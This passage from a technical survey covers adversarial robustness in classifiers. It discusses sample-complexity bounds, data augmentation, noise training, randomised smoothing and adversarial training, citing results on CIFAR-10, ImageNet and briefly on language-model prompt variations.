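Let s be the greatest distance from a point of a cube to the nearest sample in that cube. The hardest inputs in the tube are at height r, and their nearest sample may be √(r² + s²) away.

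- *The ball learner* is certain to be right only if that distance is at most 1, so s can be at most √(1 − r²).
- *The nearest-neighbour classifier* is right as long as the sample is closer than the other cube, which is at least 2 − r away. This allows s to be as large as 2√(1 − r).

Covering a k-dimensional cube takes a number of samples proportional to 1/sᵏ. The ball learner therefore needs (2/√(1 + r))ᵏ times as many, a factor of at least 2^(k/2). For r = 0.5 and k = 20, the factor is about 18,000.

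This gap depends on how little the model assumes about the learner. Its condition on the training data is stricter than any finite number of copies could enforce, but it does not restrict the learner as the earlier linear and ε-respectful assumptions did. A linear separator's margin on the training points holds across the convex hull of each class's points. On the two squares, a linear separator with margin 1 on the eight corners classifies the whole tube correctly without the other 442 samples. This helps less for real images, because few test images lie in the hull of the training images.

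Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained neural networks on the two squares against Euclidean attacks of radius 1, and tested them at the points farthest from the samples. Attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded, and even shorter ones were enough in higher dimensions. Denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 samples made the networks more robust, especially in low dimensions, but they remained less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 samples.

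Poor coverage cannot explain all of this. With 1,682 samples, every point of the squares is within 0.5 of a sample, so a network that classified every point in the balls correctly would resist perturbations up to length 0.87 in any dimension. Any failure below that length means training did not achieve the intended margin. The layout also favours the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose boundary is exactly optimal if both squares have the same grid of samples.

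On MNIST digits, perturbations aimed at an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on them. Perturbations aimed at the nearest-neighbour classifier caused errors in that classifier but not in the network.

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) replaces the ball around each training point with the point's Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. When samples are dense, these cells extend away from the data surface, where balls cover the least. The method also doesn't require choosing a radius. It improved on the best published robustness on MNIST at the time and was competitive on CIFAR-10.

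### When a large training margin means little

Even for linear classifiers, a large training margin can be misleading if there are few true examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a model in which the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the input is

x = yθ + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

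The unknown vector θ has length about √d, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). A simple learner averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ over the n training examples to get w, then classifies new inputs by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. A single example is enough for 99% accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

We can compare distances to the boundary on old and new inputs. The average w consists of θ plus leftover noise, and its length is about √(d + σ²d/n). The training points' average distance to the boundary is exactly the length of w. A new input does not share the leftover noise, so its average distance is only about d divided by the length of w. The longer w is, the larger the training distances and the smaller the distances of new inputs. For d = 10,000 and σ = 5:

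| True examples | Average distance of training points | Average distance of new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 20 |
| 10 | 187 | 53 |
| 100 | 112 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 99 |

The distances of new inputs from the boundary have a standard deviation of 5, so even the classifier trained on one example is almost always right on unperturbed inputs. The training example is 510 from the boundary, but a perturbation of length 20 changes the predicted label of about half of all new inputs.

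Schmidt and colleagues prove their results for ℓ∞ perturbations of size r, which can lower the score by r‖w‖₁. When n is small, most of w is leftover noise, and this loss is of order rσd/√n. It exceeds the average score of a new input, which is about d, until n is of order r²σ², or r²√d when σ is proportional to d^(1/4). For r between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, they show that a constant multiple of r²√d examples brings the robust error (the share of new inputs with at least one misclassified perturbation) below 1%.

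No learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times r²√d/log d examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is hardly better than always giving the same answer. The bound also applies to algorithms that first add altered copies of their examples, since they still start from n examples. Augmentation could avoid the bound only by using outside knowledge, such as a symmetry of the data, and this model has none.

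At ordinary image sizes the predicted gap is modest. For r = 1/4, and ignoring unknown constants, r²√d is about 3.5 for 32 by 32 colour images and 24 for 224 by 224 colour images.

The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

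On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified almost all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on unchanged test images was about 87%.

### Do the extra examples need labels?

Robustness may require more inputs, but later work found that the extra inputs need few labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) return to the Gaussian model and use self-training. Their learner fits a first classifier to a few labelled examples, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and averages those inputs as before.

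Some of the guessed labels are wrong. With high probability, though, enough are right that at least a sixth of θ survives in the average, while the noise shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The direction of w therefore approaches that of θ. If n₀ labels are enough for ordinary accuracy, the same order of labels is enough for robustness, together with

288·n₀·r²·√(d/n₀)

unlabelled inputs. With labels the constant is 4 instead of 288, so the proved cost of doing without them is a factor of 72 that does not grow with d.

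*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) finds the same growth for unlabelled examples, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the gap between ordinary and robust learning to more general Gaussian models. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) gives a reason that applies beyond Gaussian data. A classifier fails on an input under attack only if it mislabels the unperturbed input or if its prediction changes under an allowed perturbation, and checking for such a change requires no label.

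In the model of Carmon and colleagues, if only a tenth of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, the learner needs ten times as many relevant inputs as it would if all of them did, or 100 times as many inputs in total.

Carmon and colleagues also tested the idea on images. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 55.4% to 62.5%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 0% accuracy under attack, so the network also had to train for robustness on the new images. On SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, adding 531,000 extra images with their labels removed raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and restoring the true labels raised it by at most one more point.

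### Robustness with arbitrary classes of classifiers

Learning theory also gives guarantees without assuming a particular data distribution. These guarantees depend on the VC dimension v, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, v = d + 1. An ERM needs on the order of v/τ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to bring the ordinary error below τ.

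For linear classifiers, guaranteeing robustness on new inputs takes almost no more training points than guaranteeing accuracy. A linear separator resists every Euclidean perturbation of x shorter than r exactly when y(⟨w, x⟩ + b) ≥ r‖w‖. This condition is still linear in the example, with one more constant, so the dimension that controls learning rises to at most d + 2. If n is large compared with d/τ, up to a logarithmic factor, then every separator with margin r on the training points almost certainly resists such perturbations on all but a fraction τ of new inputs. For 32 by 32 colour images and τ = 0.1, d/τ is about 31,000.

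For other classes, fitting the training data robustly may not be enough. A robust ERM is a classifier in the class that minimises the number of training points with any misclassified perturbation. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, give an example with VC dimension 1 in which it fails:

1. Place 1,000 points far apart on a line. Each classifier in the class corresponds to a choice of 500 of them.
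2. A classifier labels every input negative, except for a sequence of isolated inputs that closes in on each of its chosen points. The sequence for a chosen point c is c + r/p, c + r/p², c + r/p³ and so on, where p is a prime number that belongs to that classifier alone.
3. No input gets a positive label from two different classifiers, so the VC dimension is 1. But each classifier has zero margin at its 500 chosen points.
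4. The data are spread evenly over 500 of the points, all with negative labels. The classifier that chose the other 500 is perfectly robust.

A sample of 250 examples contains at most 250 of the 500 data points. At least a third of the remaining points are also data points, and the sample doesn't show which ones. Any classifier the learner picks from the class therefore has an expected robust error of at least one third. Any fixed number of examples becomes too small when the line has enough points.

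Accepting a smaller radius does not help, because the misclassified inputs come arbitrarily close to the chosen points. But the misclassified inputs are isolated, so replacing each input's label with the majority label in a small interval around it removes all the errors.

### Smoothing and a net of perturbations

To make this majority smoothing work in general, Ashtiani and colleagues require robustness at radius r but compare the learner with the best classifier at radius (1 + t)r, where t is the tolerance. In the simplest case, some classifier in the class makes no errors at the larger radius.

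Their learner finds a robust ERM h at radius (1 + t)r, then gives each input the majority label of h within distance tr. The proof replaces the infinitely many perturbations of an input with a finite set:

1. *An error after smoothing means many errors before it.* Suppose the smoothed classifier mislabels a point z within r of a new input x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the ball of radius tr around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + t)r around x and makes up (t/(1 + t))^d of its volume. So h is wrong on more than a share η = ⅓(t/(1 + t))^d of the larger ball.
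2. *A finite net catches every such classifier.* VC theory guarantees a set of k points in the larger ball, with k about v/η up to a logarithmic factor, that includes a mistake of every classifier in the class that is wrong on at least a share η of the ball. If h is right on the whole net, the smoothed classifier is right everywhere within r of x.
3. *A net of k points costs only a factor of log k.* The nets of n examples contain nk points. A class of VC dimension v can label them in at most about (e·nk/v)^v ways, where e ≈ 2.718. To produce all 2ⁿ patterns of robust success and failure, n can therefore be at most of order v·log k.

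The net is exponentially large in d, but log k is only about log v + d·log(1 + 1/t). Up to logarithmic factors, the number of true examples needed is

[v(log v + d·log(1 + 1/t)) + log(1/δ)] / τ,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For 32 by 32 colour images and t = 0.1, the net has more than 10^3,199 points per image, while its logarithm is about 7,400.

The net is used only in the proof, so the learner doesn't have to construct it. The learner needs a robust ERM over the whole ball, which adversarial training only approximates for neural networks. If no classifier in the class is robust on all the data, a second method fits h on a fine grid and gives each input the label of the nearest grid point. The number of examples then grows with 1/τ² instead of 1/τ.

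Unlabelled inputs can replace most of the labels here too. With enough of them, the number of labels needed depends mainly on a smaller dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while giving all points in each input's ball the same label. In the prime-number example this dimension is zero, because no classifier labels a whole ball positive.

### One random copy per example

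Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, analyse a method much closer to ordinary augmentation. The method replaces each true example with one random copy, drawn uniformly from the ball of radius (1 + t)r. It then fits an ordinary ERM to the copies and smooths the result in the same way. It does not search for worst-case perturbations.

Smoothing requires a number of true examples that grows exponentially with the dimension d. Ordinary learning theory limits the share of random copies that h mislabels on average over all inputs, but smoothing needs that share to be below ⅓(t/(1 + t))^d in almost every ball. To ensure this for all but a share τ of new inputs, the average must be below τ times this threshold, which multiplies the number of examples by 3(1 + 1/t)^d. With t = 1, the multiplier is about 3,000 in 10 dimensions and about 10^925 in 3,072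 dimensions.

The net argument suggests that the exponential factor can be moved from the number of true examples to the number of copies per example. If each example had about v/η random copies instead of one, the copies would act as a net, and the number of true examples would again be roughly linear in d.

Without tolerance, random copies can fail even on a line. Ashtiani and colleagues put a positive point at −1 and a negative point at 1 and require robustness to any perturbation shorter than 1. Only a threshold at exactly 0 achieves this. Random copies leave a gap around 0, and an ordinary ERM may return any threshold in that gap. If it returns 0.01, a perturbation of length 0.995 flips the negative point, and the robust error is one half. Requiring robustness only within a slightly smaller radius solves the problem. Strict linear separators faced the same limit earlier, since finitely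 many added points could force a margin close to γ* but never γ* itself.

### Bagging removes the dependence on dimension

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, shows that the number of true examples need not depend on d or t at all. The method, known as bagging, draws many random samples with replacement from the training data, finds a robust ERM for each, and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, then with probability at least 1 − δ the robust error of the vote is at most

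C·(v + log(1/δ)) / n

for a constant C. The result holds for any set of allowed perturbations, and the previous best bound without tolerance was exponential in v.

A single robust ERM may be wrong somewhere near most new inputs, as in the prime-number example. The vote works because ERMs trained on different samples rarely make the same mistake. The proof starts with any fixed rule that moves each input to one of its allowed perturbations. Every robust ERM classifies the moved training points correctly, so it is an ordinary ERM on data moved by that rule, with an average error of about v/n. This bound also holds for the rule that moves each input to the perturbation that the largest share of ERMs mislabels, so for most inputs only a small minority of the ERMs is wrong even at the worst perturbation. In the prime-number example, no two different classifiers label the same input positive, so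 a vote among any three different ones is negative everywhere.

Bagging needs more computation instead of more data. The number of robust ERMs must be of the order of the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after exchanging the roles of inputs and classifiers. This dimension is about v for linear classifiers, but as large as 2^(v+1) − 1 for some classes. Montasser proves that, for some classes, any learner that finds fewer robust ERMs than the dual VC dimension has a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has.

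### When the classes touch

If inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together, no classifier is robust on all of them, however much data it is trained on. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) study inputs that fill a d-dimensional cube, where the probability of the positive label varies smoothly. They compare a learner's error under Euclidean attacks of radius r with the lowest possible error without attacks.

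In a typical case, where the probability changes at a bounded rate and few inputs have a probability near one half, the best achievable difference is of order

n^(−2/(d+2)) + r.

The first term shrinks slowly as n grows. In 10 dimensions, halving it takes 64 times as many examples. The second term does not depend on n. A classifier that uses both labels must switch between them somewhere, and an attack can change the predicted label of any input within r of the switch. A classifier that always predicts the same label avoids this but mislabels the inputs on one side.

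If the probability varies less smoothly, the best boundary can be more irregular, with more inputs within distance r of it. The second term can then be of order r^(2/3), which for r = 0.01 is about 0.046 instead of 0.01. If the classes are separated by a gap wider than 2r, a boundary in the middle of the gap eliminates this term. Ashtiani and colleagues cite evidence of such gaps in several real data sets.

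## What do experiments on neural networks show?

Image networks often have decision boundaries very close to their training images, but random noise rarely pushes an image across them. Training on noisy copies of the images has improved robustness moderately in some experiments and not at all in others. Adversarial training works better, especially with millions of generated images, but under attack the strongest CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify about a quarter of test images.

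### How often noise flips a label

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial attacks to random noise on the same images. They split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, one for each pair of classes, and trained a small convolutional network on each. For every correctly classified image, they found the direction in which the loss rises fastest and tried 256 step lengths along it, up to 5. The attack length is the shortest step that changed the label.

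They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each image that the attack could flip, drawing them from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack length. An image counted as flipped if any perturbation changed its label. They ran a similar test on a ready-made ImageNet network, ResNet50.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped by the attack | 89.96% | 94.2% |
| Of these, flipped by noise 2 times as large | 0.17% | Almost none |
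| Of these, flipped by noise 5 times as large | 2.57% | Almost none |
| Of these, flipped by noise 10 times as large | 40.57% | 2.5% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are medians over nine of the 45 class pairs. With noise ten times as large as the attack, the share of flipped images ranges from 4.7% for deer and horses to 58.8% for dogs and trucks. The median over all 45 pairs is 29%.

The results for training images were almost the same. In the median problem, the network labelled 99.7% of its training images correctly, and the attack changed the predicted label for 92% of those. These networks therefore fit their training data almost perfectly but had very small margins at most training points.

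### Why noise flips more labels than a flat boundary predicts

Sutton and colleagues explain the rarity of flips with a bound for flat boundaries. If the boundary is at distance m from an image and the noise comes from a ball of radius r, a noisy copy crosses the boundary with probability at most

½ · (1 − m²/r²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072. With r = 10m, the bound is about 1 in 10 million per copy, so 2,000 copies would flip at most 0.02% of images. In the experiment, 40.57% flipped, about 2,000 times as many. With r = 5m, 2,000 copies would flip fewer than one image in 10²⁴, but 2.57% flipped in the experiment. The bound correctly predicts that noise is a poor way to find the boundary, but its values are far too low for these networks.

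Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the attack. It follows a single direction, computed once at the original image, so its length is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. The 256 lengths it tries are also about 0.02 apart, so it overstates the distance for images almost on the boundary.

A modest overestimate of the distance to the boundary would be enough to produce flips. If a flat boundary's true distance is 0.61 times the attack length, 2,000 copies with noise ten times the attack length have an even chance of producing a flip. Sutton and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an attack length of 1.94, where noise of length 19.4 changed the label of 83 of 2,000 copies. A flat boundary would have to be only 0.61 away to produce that many flips. For a picture of an aeroplane with an attack length of 0.39, 4 of 2,000 copies changed label, which would correspond to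 a flat boundary 0.20 away.

Curvature can have the same effect. Suppose the region with the correct label is a ball of radius 50m, and the image lies 49m from the centre, at distance m from the edge. Noise of length 10m moves the image almost entirely sideways. By Pythagoras, its new distance from the centre is about √(49² + 10²)·m, or 50.01m, which is just outside the ball. About half the noisy copies therefore get the wrong label, although the boundary looks nearly flat close to the image. With noise of length 2m, the distance is about 49.04m, and virtually every copy keeps its label.

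The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. A stronger attack would help by showing how much of the discrepancy disappears when the estimated distances get shorter.

### How noise can measure the distance

Noise becomes informative once it is long enough. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. If the boundary is flat and a share μ of the noisy copies gets the wrong label, the distance from the image to the boundary is exactly

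−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. An error rate of 1% gives a distance of 2.33σ. The noise itself has length of about √d·σ, or 55σ for a CIFAR-10 image, so it is about 24 times as long as the distance it measures. Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times, where a flat boundary produces almost no errors. The two sets of experiments therefore agree better than they seem to.

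For each image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They used this level to predict the distance to the nearest error, assuming a flat decision boundary, and compared the prediction with the distance to the nearest error that an iterative attack could find. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the two distances were close for most images. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as near as one should expect from the networks' errors on noisy images.

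The nearest error can still be much closer than predicted. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to copies of one panda photograph, the network labeled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.189, but an attack aimed at any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the distance from noisy images to errors, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. If a share μ < ½ of an image's noisy copies is misclassified, at least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For half the copies to be more than 0.5 from any error at σ = 0.1, the error rate must be below about 3 in 10 million. The inequality does not limit the clean image's distance from an error, which may be larger or smaller than this bound.

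Noise tests have another limitation, because in high dimensions a margin can be large enough to make a classifier look stable under noise but too small to make it hard to attack. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with two half-balls of radius 1, one per class, whose flat faces are opposite each other across the boundary. If the faces touch, most points in high dimensions lie extremely close to the boundary, and noise of length 1 flips about a quarter of labels in any large dimension. If a fixed gap separates the faces, the flip rate from noise of a fixed length shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows.

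### Does training on noise help?

Sutton and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images, adding new noise to an image each time they used it. The table shows their results for noise drawn from a ball, averaged over nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Pixel values are between 0 and 1.

| Noise radius in training | Noise per colour value (σ) | Test accuracy | Correct test images the attack flips | Mean attack length |
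|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 3.2 | 0.06 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Noise drawn from a cube instead of a ball gave similar results. Weak noise roughly halved the attack length, and strong noise returned it to about its original level but lowered accuracy by five to nine percentage points. Even the small increase at the highest noise level may be misleading because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, a less accurate network tends to misclassify images near the boundary, and those images then drop out of the average.

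The drop under weak noise may occur because the one-step attack overestimates the distance to the boundary less, even if the boundary has not moved closer. Training with noise can smooth the loss, so that its gradient points more accurately toward the nearest error. The share of images whose predicted class flips is also a coarse measure here, because it counts attacks up to length 5, ten times the usual Euclidean test radius for CIFAR-10.

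The weakest noise was unlikely to help anyway. With σ = 0.06, only about 1 noisy copy in 4,000 crosses a flat boundary at distance 0.2, and essentially none cross one at distance 0.5, so the copies barely push a boundary that far away any further. The upper bound on the margin from spherical noise also implies that, even for linear classifiers, the million copies used in each of these training runs could not guarantee a margin of more than about 0.35.

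Ford and colleagues got better results with a larger network and noise of varying strength, up to σ = 0.4. Noise training increased both the noise level the network tolerated and the distance to the nearest error that an iterative attack found. It improved noise tolerance more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance less.

After training with noise of σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. More noisy copies of the same photographs are unlikely to close this gap, which resembles the one Schmidt and colleagues found for attacked images.

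Noise training also raised average accuracy on ImageNet pictures with various kinds of damage, from 45.0% to 52.6%. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on pictures with Gaussian noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on pictures with fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on low-contrast pictures.

### A direct comparison from October 2026

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, compared noise training and adversarial training as ways to enlarge margins. They built a detector that rejects an input without classifying it if the input seems too close to the boundary. The detector estimates how fast the network's scores change near the input, then uses that estimate to check whether the gap between the top two scores could close within a chosen Euclidean radius.

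The detector therefore rejects a clean image when the image's margin looks too small. The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 test images that one version of the detector rejected, for the same network design trained in three ways. The noise had σ = 0.25, and the adversarial training used perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5.

| Radius | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
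|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6% | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.1 | 29.9% | 13.8% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 75.8% | 35.4% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 51.5% | 32.2% |

At every radius, noise training reduced the rejection rate by about 70% as much as adversarial training did, a considerably better result for noise than Sutton and colleagues found. But the rejection rate is an indirect measure of margin, since it depends on a local estimate of how fast the scores change. Training could lower the rejection rate by making this estimate smaller or more stable, without increasing the margin. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the ranking of the two methods than for the size of the difference between them.

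### A few fixed copies

Chernyak, Raj and colleagues (2021), in *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy*, tested a setup closer to that of the counting theorems. Before training, they made ten noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image by shifting each colour value by a random amount of up to 16/255. They kept these copies fixed throughout training, and repeated the experiment with five different sets of copies.

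The networks averaged 91.6% accuracy on clean test images. Under gradient attacks that could change each value by up to 8/255, accuracy averaged 52% after 7 attack steps, 46% after 20 and 41% after 100. The best of the five networks was still 52% accurate after 100 steps. Chernyak and colleagues compare this favourably with a standard adversarially trained network, which had 45% accuracy.

The adversarially trained network lost less than one point of accuracy between 20 and 100 attack steps, while the networks trained on fixed copies lost nearly six on average. The accuracy of the fixed-copy networks might therefore fall further under a longer or better attack. Their results also varied widely between sets of copies, with a standard deviation of 11 points at 100 steps.

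On SVHN, a data set of house numbers, accuracy after 100 attack steps was 70% with ten copies per image and 80% with twenty. Both counts are far below the 3,073 copies that a guarantee for an isolated image would need, so any real gain must come from how the network learns, not from the copies ruling out every fragile classifier.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise can supply a guarantee for a neural network if the classifier also uses it at prediction time. Randomised smoothing starts with any base classifier f, adds fresh Gaussian noise to an input many times, and returns the label that f gives most often. Call the resulting smoothed classifier g. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, restate the main theorem, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If f gives the top label with probability at least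 p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, then g keeps its answer under any Euclidean perturbation shorter than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, it is 0.58.

This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used for flat boundaries, and the proof explains why:

1. Consider the set of inputs to which f gives the top label. Noise around x lands in this set with probability p_A.
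2. Moving x by a distance s moves the whole cloud of noise with it. Among all sets that the original cloud hits with probability p_A, the one that loses the most probability is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the move.
3. For that half-space, the probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ). This stays above one half as long as s is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).
4. Any other set loses no more than the half-space, so the top label still wins.

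The theorem places no condition on f, whose decision boundary may be arbitrarily close to x. A very small region of wrong labels near the image hardly affects the vote, so the guarantee comes from the averaging. Training with noise makes the guarantee useful, because a network trained without noisy images often mislabels them, which lowers p_A and shrinks the radius.

Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples, because so few samples cross the nearby boundary. That is a problem when using noise of a fixed length to look for weaknesses in f, but not for the certificate, which concerns g and needs only an estimate of p_A. Also, if σ is fixed, the length of the noise grows like √d, so the flip rate at a flat boundary does not shrink with the dimension.

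Smoothing requires many predictions per input. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies do, the radius is still only 3.81σ. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a version that used 512 noisy copies took about 3.8 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics processor.

### Why smoothing struggles with changes to every pixel

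The most common robustness test limits the change to each colour value (the ℓ∞ norm), not the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. To certify that length with p_A = 0.99, smoothing requires noise with σ = 0.75, on colour values that range from 0 to 1. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the length is 12.2 and σ must be 5.2, which is so much noise that the base classifier can recognise little of the image.

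Other kinds of noise have the same problem. Blum and colleagues prove that if a noise distribution certifies an ℓ∞ radius for every possible base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the colour values. The proof uses the fact that the noise around an image and the noise around its perturbed version must overlap so much that no classifier can reliably tell them apart. In high dimensions, an ℓ∞ perturbation can be very long, so only very wide noise overlaps enough.

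Their explicit bound requires less noise than the Gaussian figures. For a 224 by 224 image, a radius of 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points for the top label, it requires average noise of about 0.6 per colour value, which is still more than half the range of a pixel. The theorem limits only certificates that work for every base classifier, so a method that uses special properties of one network could do better.

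### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training avoids noise at prediction time, but it leads to a form of overfitting called robust overfitting. Accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising as training continues, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation stronger than the standard crops and flips can improve robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the network's weights over the course of training. For years, stronger augmentation had added little to the best robust accuracy. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, was among the most effective methods. Their best network reached 60.07% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255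 on CIFAR-10 without any outside images, 2.93 points above the previous best.

Crops and mixed images can improve a margin indirectly by giving adversarial training more varied starting points, which the adversarial step then perturbs in damaging directions.

Researchers disagree about how to treat training images that lie close to the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues list two methods that give these images more weight and three that reduce their weight or their perturbations. In their own experiments, perturbing these images moderately rather than fully improved accuracy on clean images and had little effect on robustness. If that result holds more widely, using the same perturbation radius for every image loses some accuracy for little gain in robustness.

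### Millions of generated images

The largest gains in robust accuracy have come from adding more images. Carmon and colleagues had already raised it with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. Their network reached 93.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images and 70.69% under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255.

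The generator had learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The gain does not conflict with the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, because photographs, unlike the data in their model, have structure that the generator's design can use. Unlike noisy copies, the generated images are new examples, spread over parts of the data that the original photographs don't cover.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised robust accuracy to about 74% by balancing network size, the amount of generated data and its quality. Their scaling curves suggest that further gains will be slow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises the results as showing that robust accuracy grows with network and data size but levels off near 90%. This is partly because some attacked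 images no longer show their original class clearly, so people misclassify them too. Higher-quality generated images make training more efficient, while poor ones limit the gains from larger networks and more data.

These robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses for every entry. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks on the CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, the newest from 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026) selected ten of these networks for its tests, and their robust accuracies ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. The number of training images does not explain such differences by itself, because the networks also differ in size and training method.

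Attacks can miss errors, so a robust accuracy of 74% does not prove that 74% of test images have a margin of 8/255. The certified radius from smoothing is proven, apart from a small chance of sampling error, but it usually covers only smaller perturbations.

### Noise and margins in language models

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) studied harmless changes to prompts, such as typing errors, invisible characters and different formatting. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on classification tasks in which the model's first word gives the answer.

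Suppose the model answers "yes" when a score M(x) is positive. Even a large positive score may not protect against random changes to the prompt, because they can shift the average score as well as add variation. If M(x) = 1 and typing errors lower the score by 1.5 on average with little variation, the model gets the clean prompt right and nearly every altered prompt wrong.

Zhou and colleagues derive a bound with one term for each effect. Let C be the largest average shift over k prompts, let each of d coordinates of the model's internal input change independently by at most c, and let L limit how fast the score can change. With probability at least 1 − φ, no prompt's score changes by more than

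C + cL · √(2d · ln(2k/φ)).

They conclude that a small L does not ensure robustness by itself, because C may be large. That conclusion is too strong for this formula. If L refers to Euclidean distance, no change in the score, including the average shift, can exceed cL√d, which is already less than the second term. A small enough L would therefore be sufficient. Their point is sounder for models where L is huge or does not exist. For those models, they give a second bound that uses the variance of the score instead, and the variance can be small even when the shift is large.

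The same effect occurs with images because of the second-derivative term in the earlier expansion for small noise. In the ball-shaped region described earlier, for example, noise moves the image outwards on average, although no single direction of noise is special.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a constant from the score. On one task, Zhou and colleagues found that a suitable constant improved accuracy on altered prompts. Subtracting a constant cannot help if the changes push "yes" and "no" prompts towards each other by equal amounts, and they also observed such cases. They selected only tasks where altered prompts reduced performance by more than 1%, so the experiments do not show how common the problem is. They also did not test prompts chosen by an attacker.

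### Choosing noise, copies and tests

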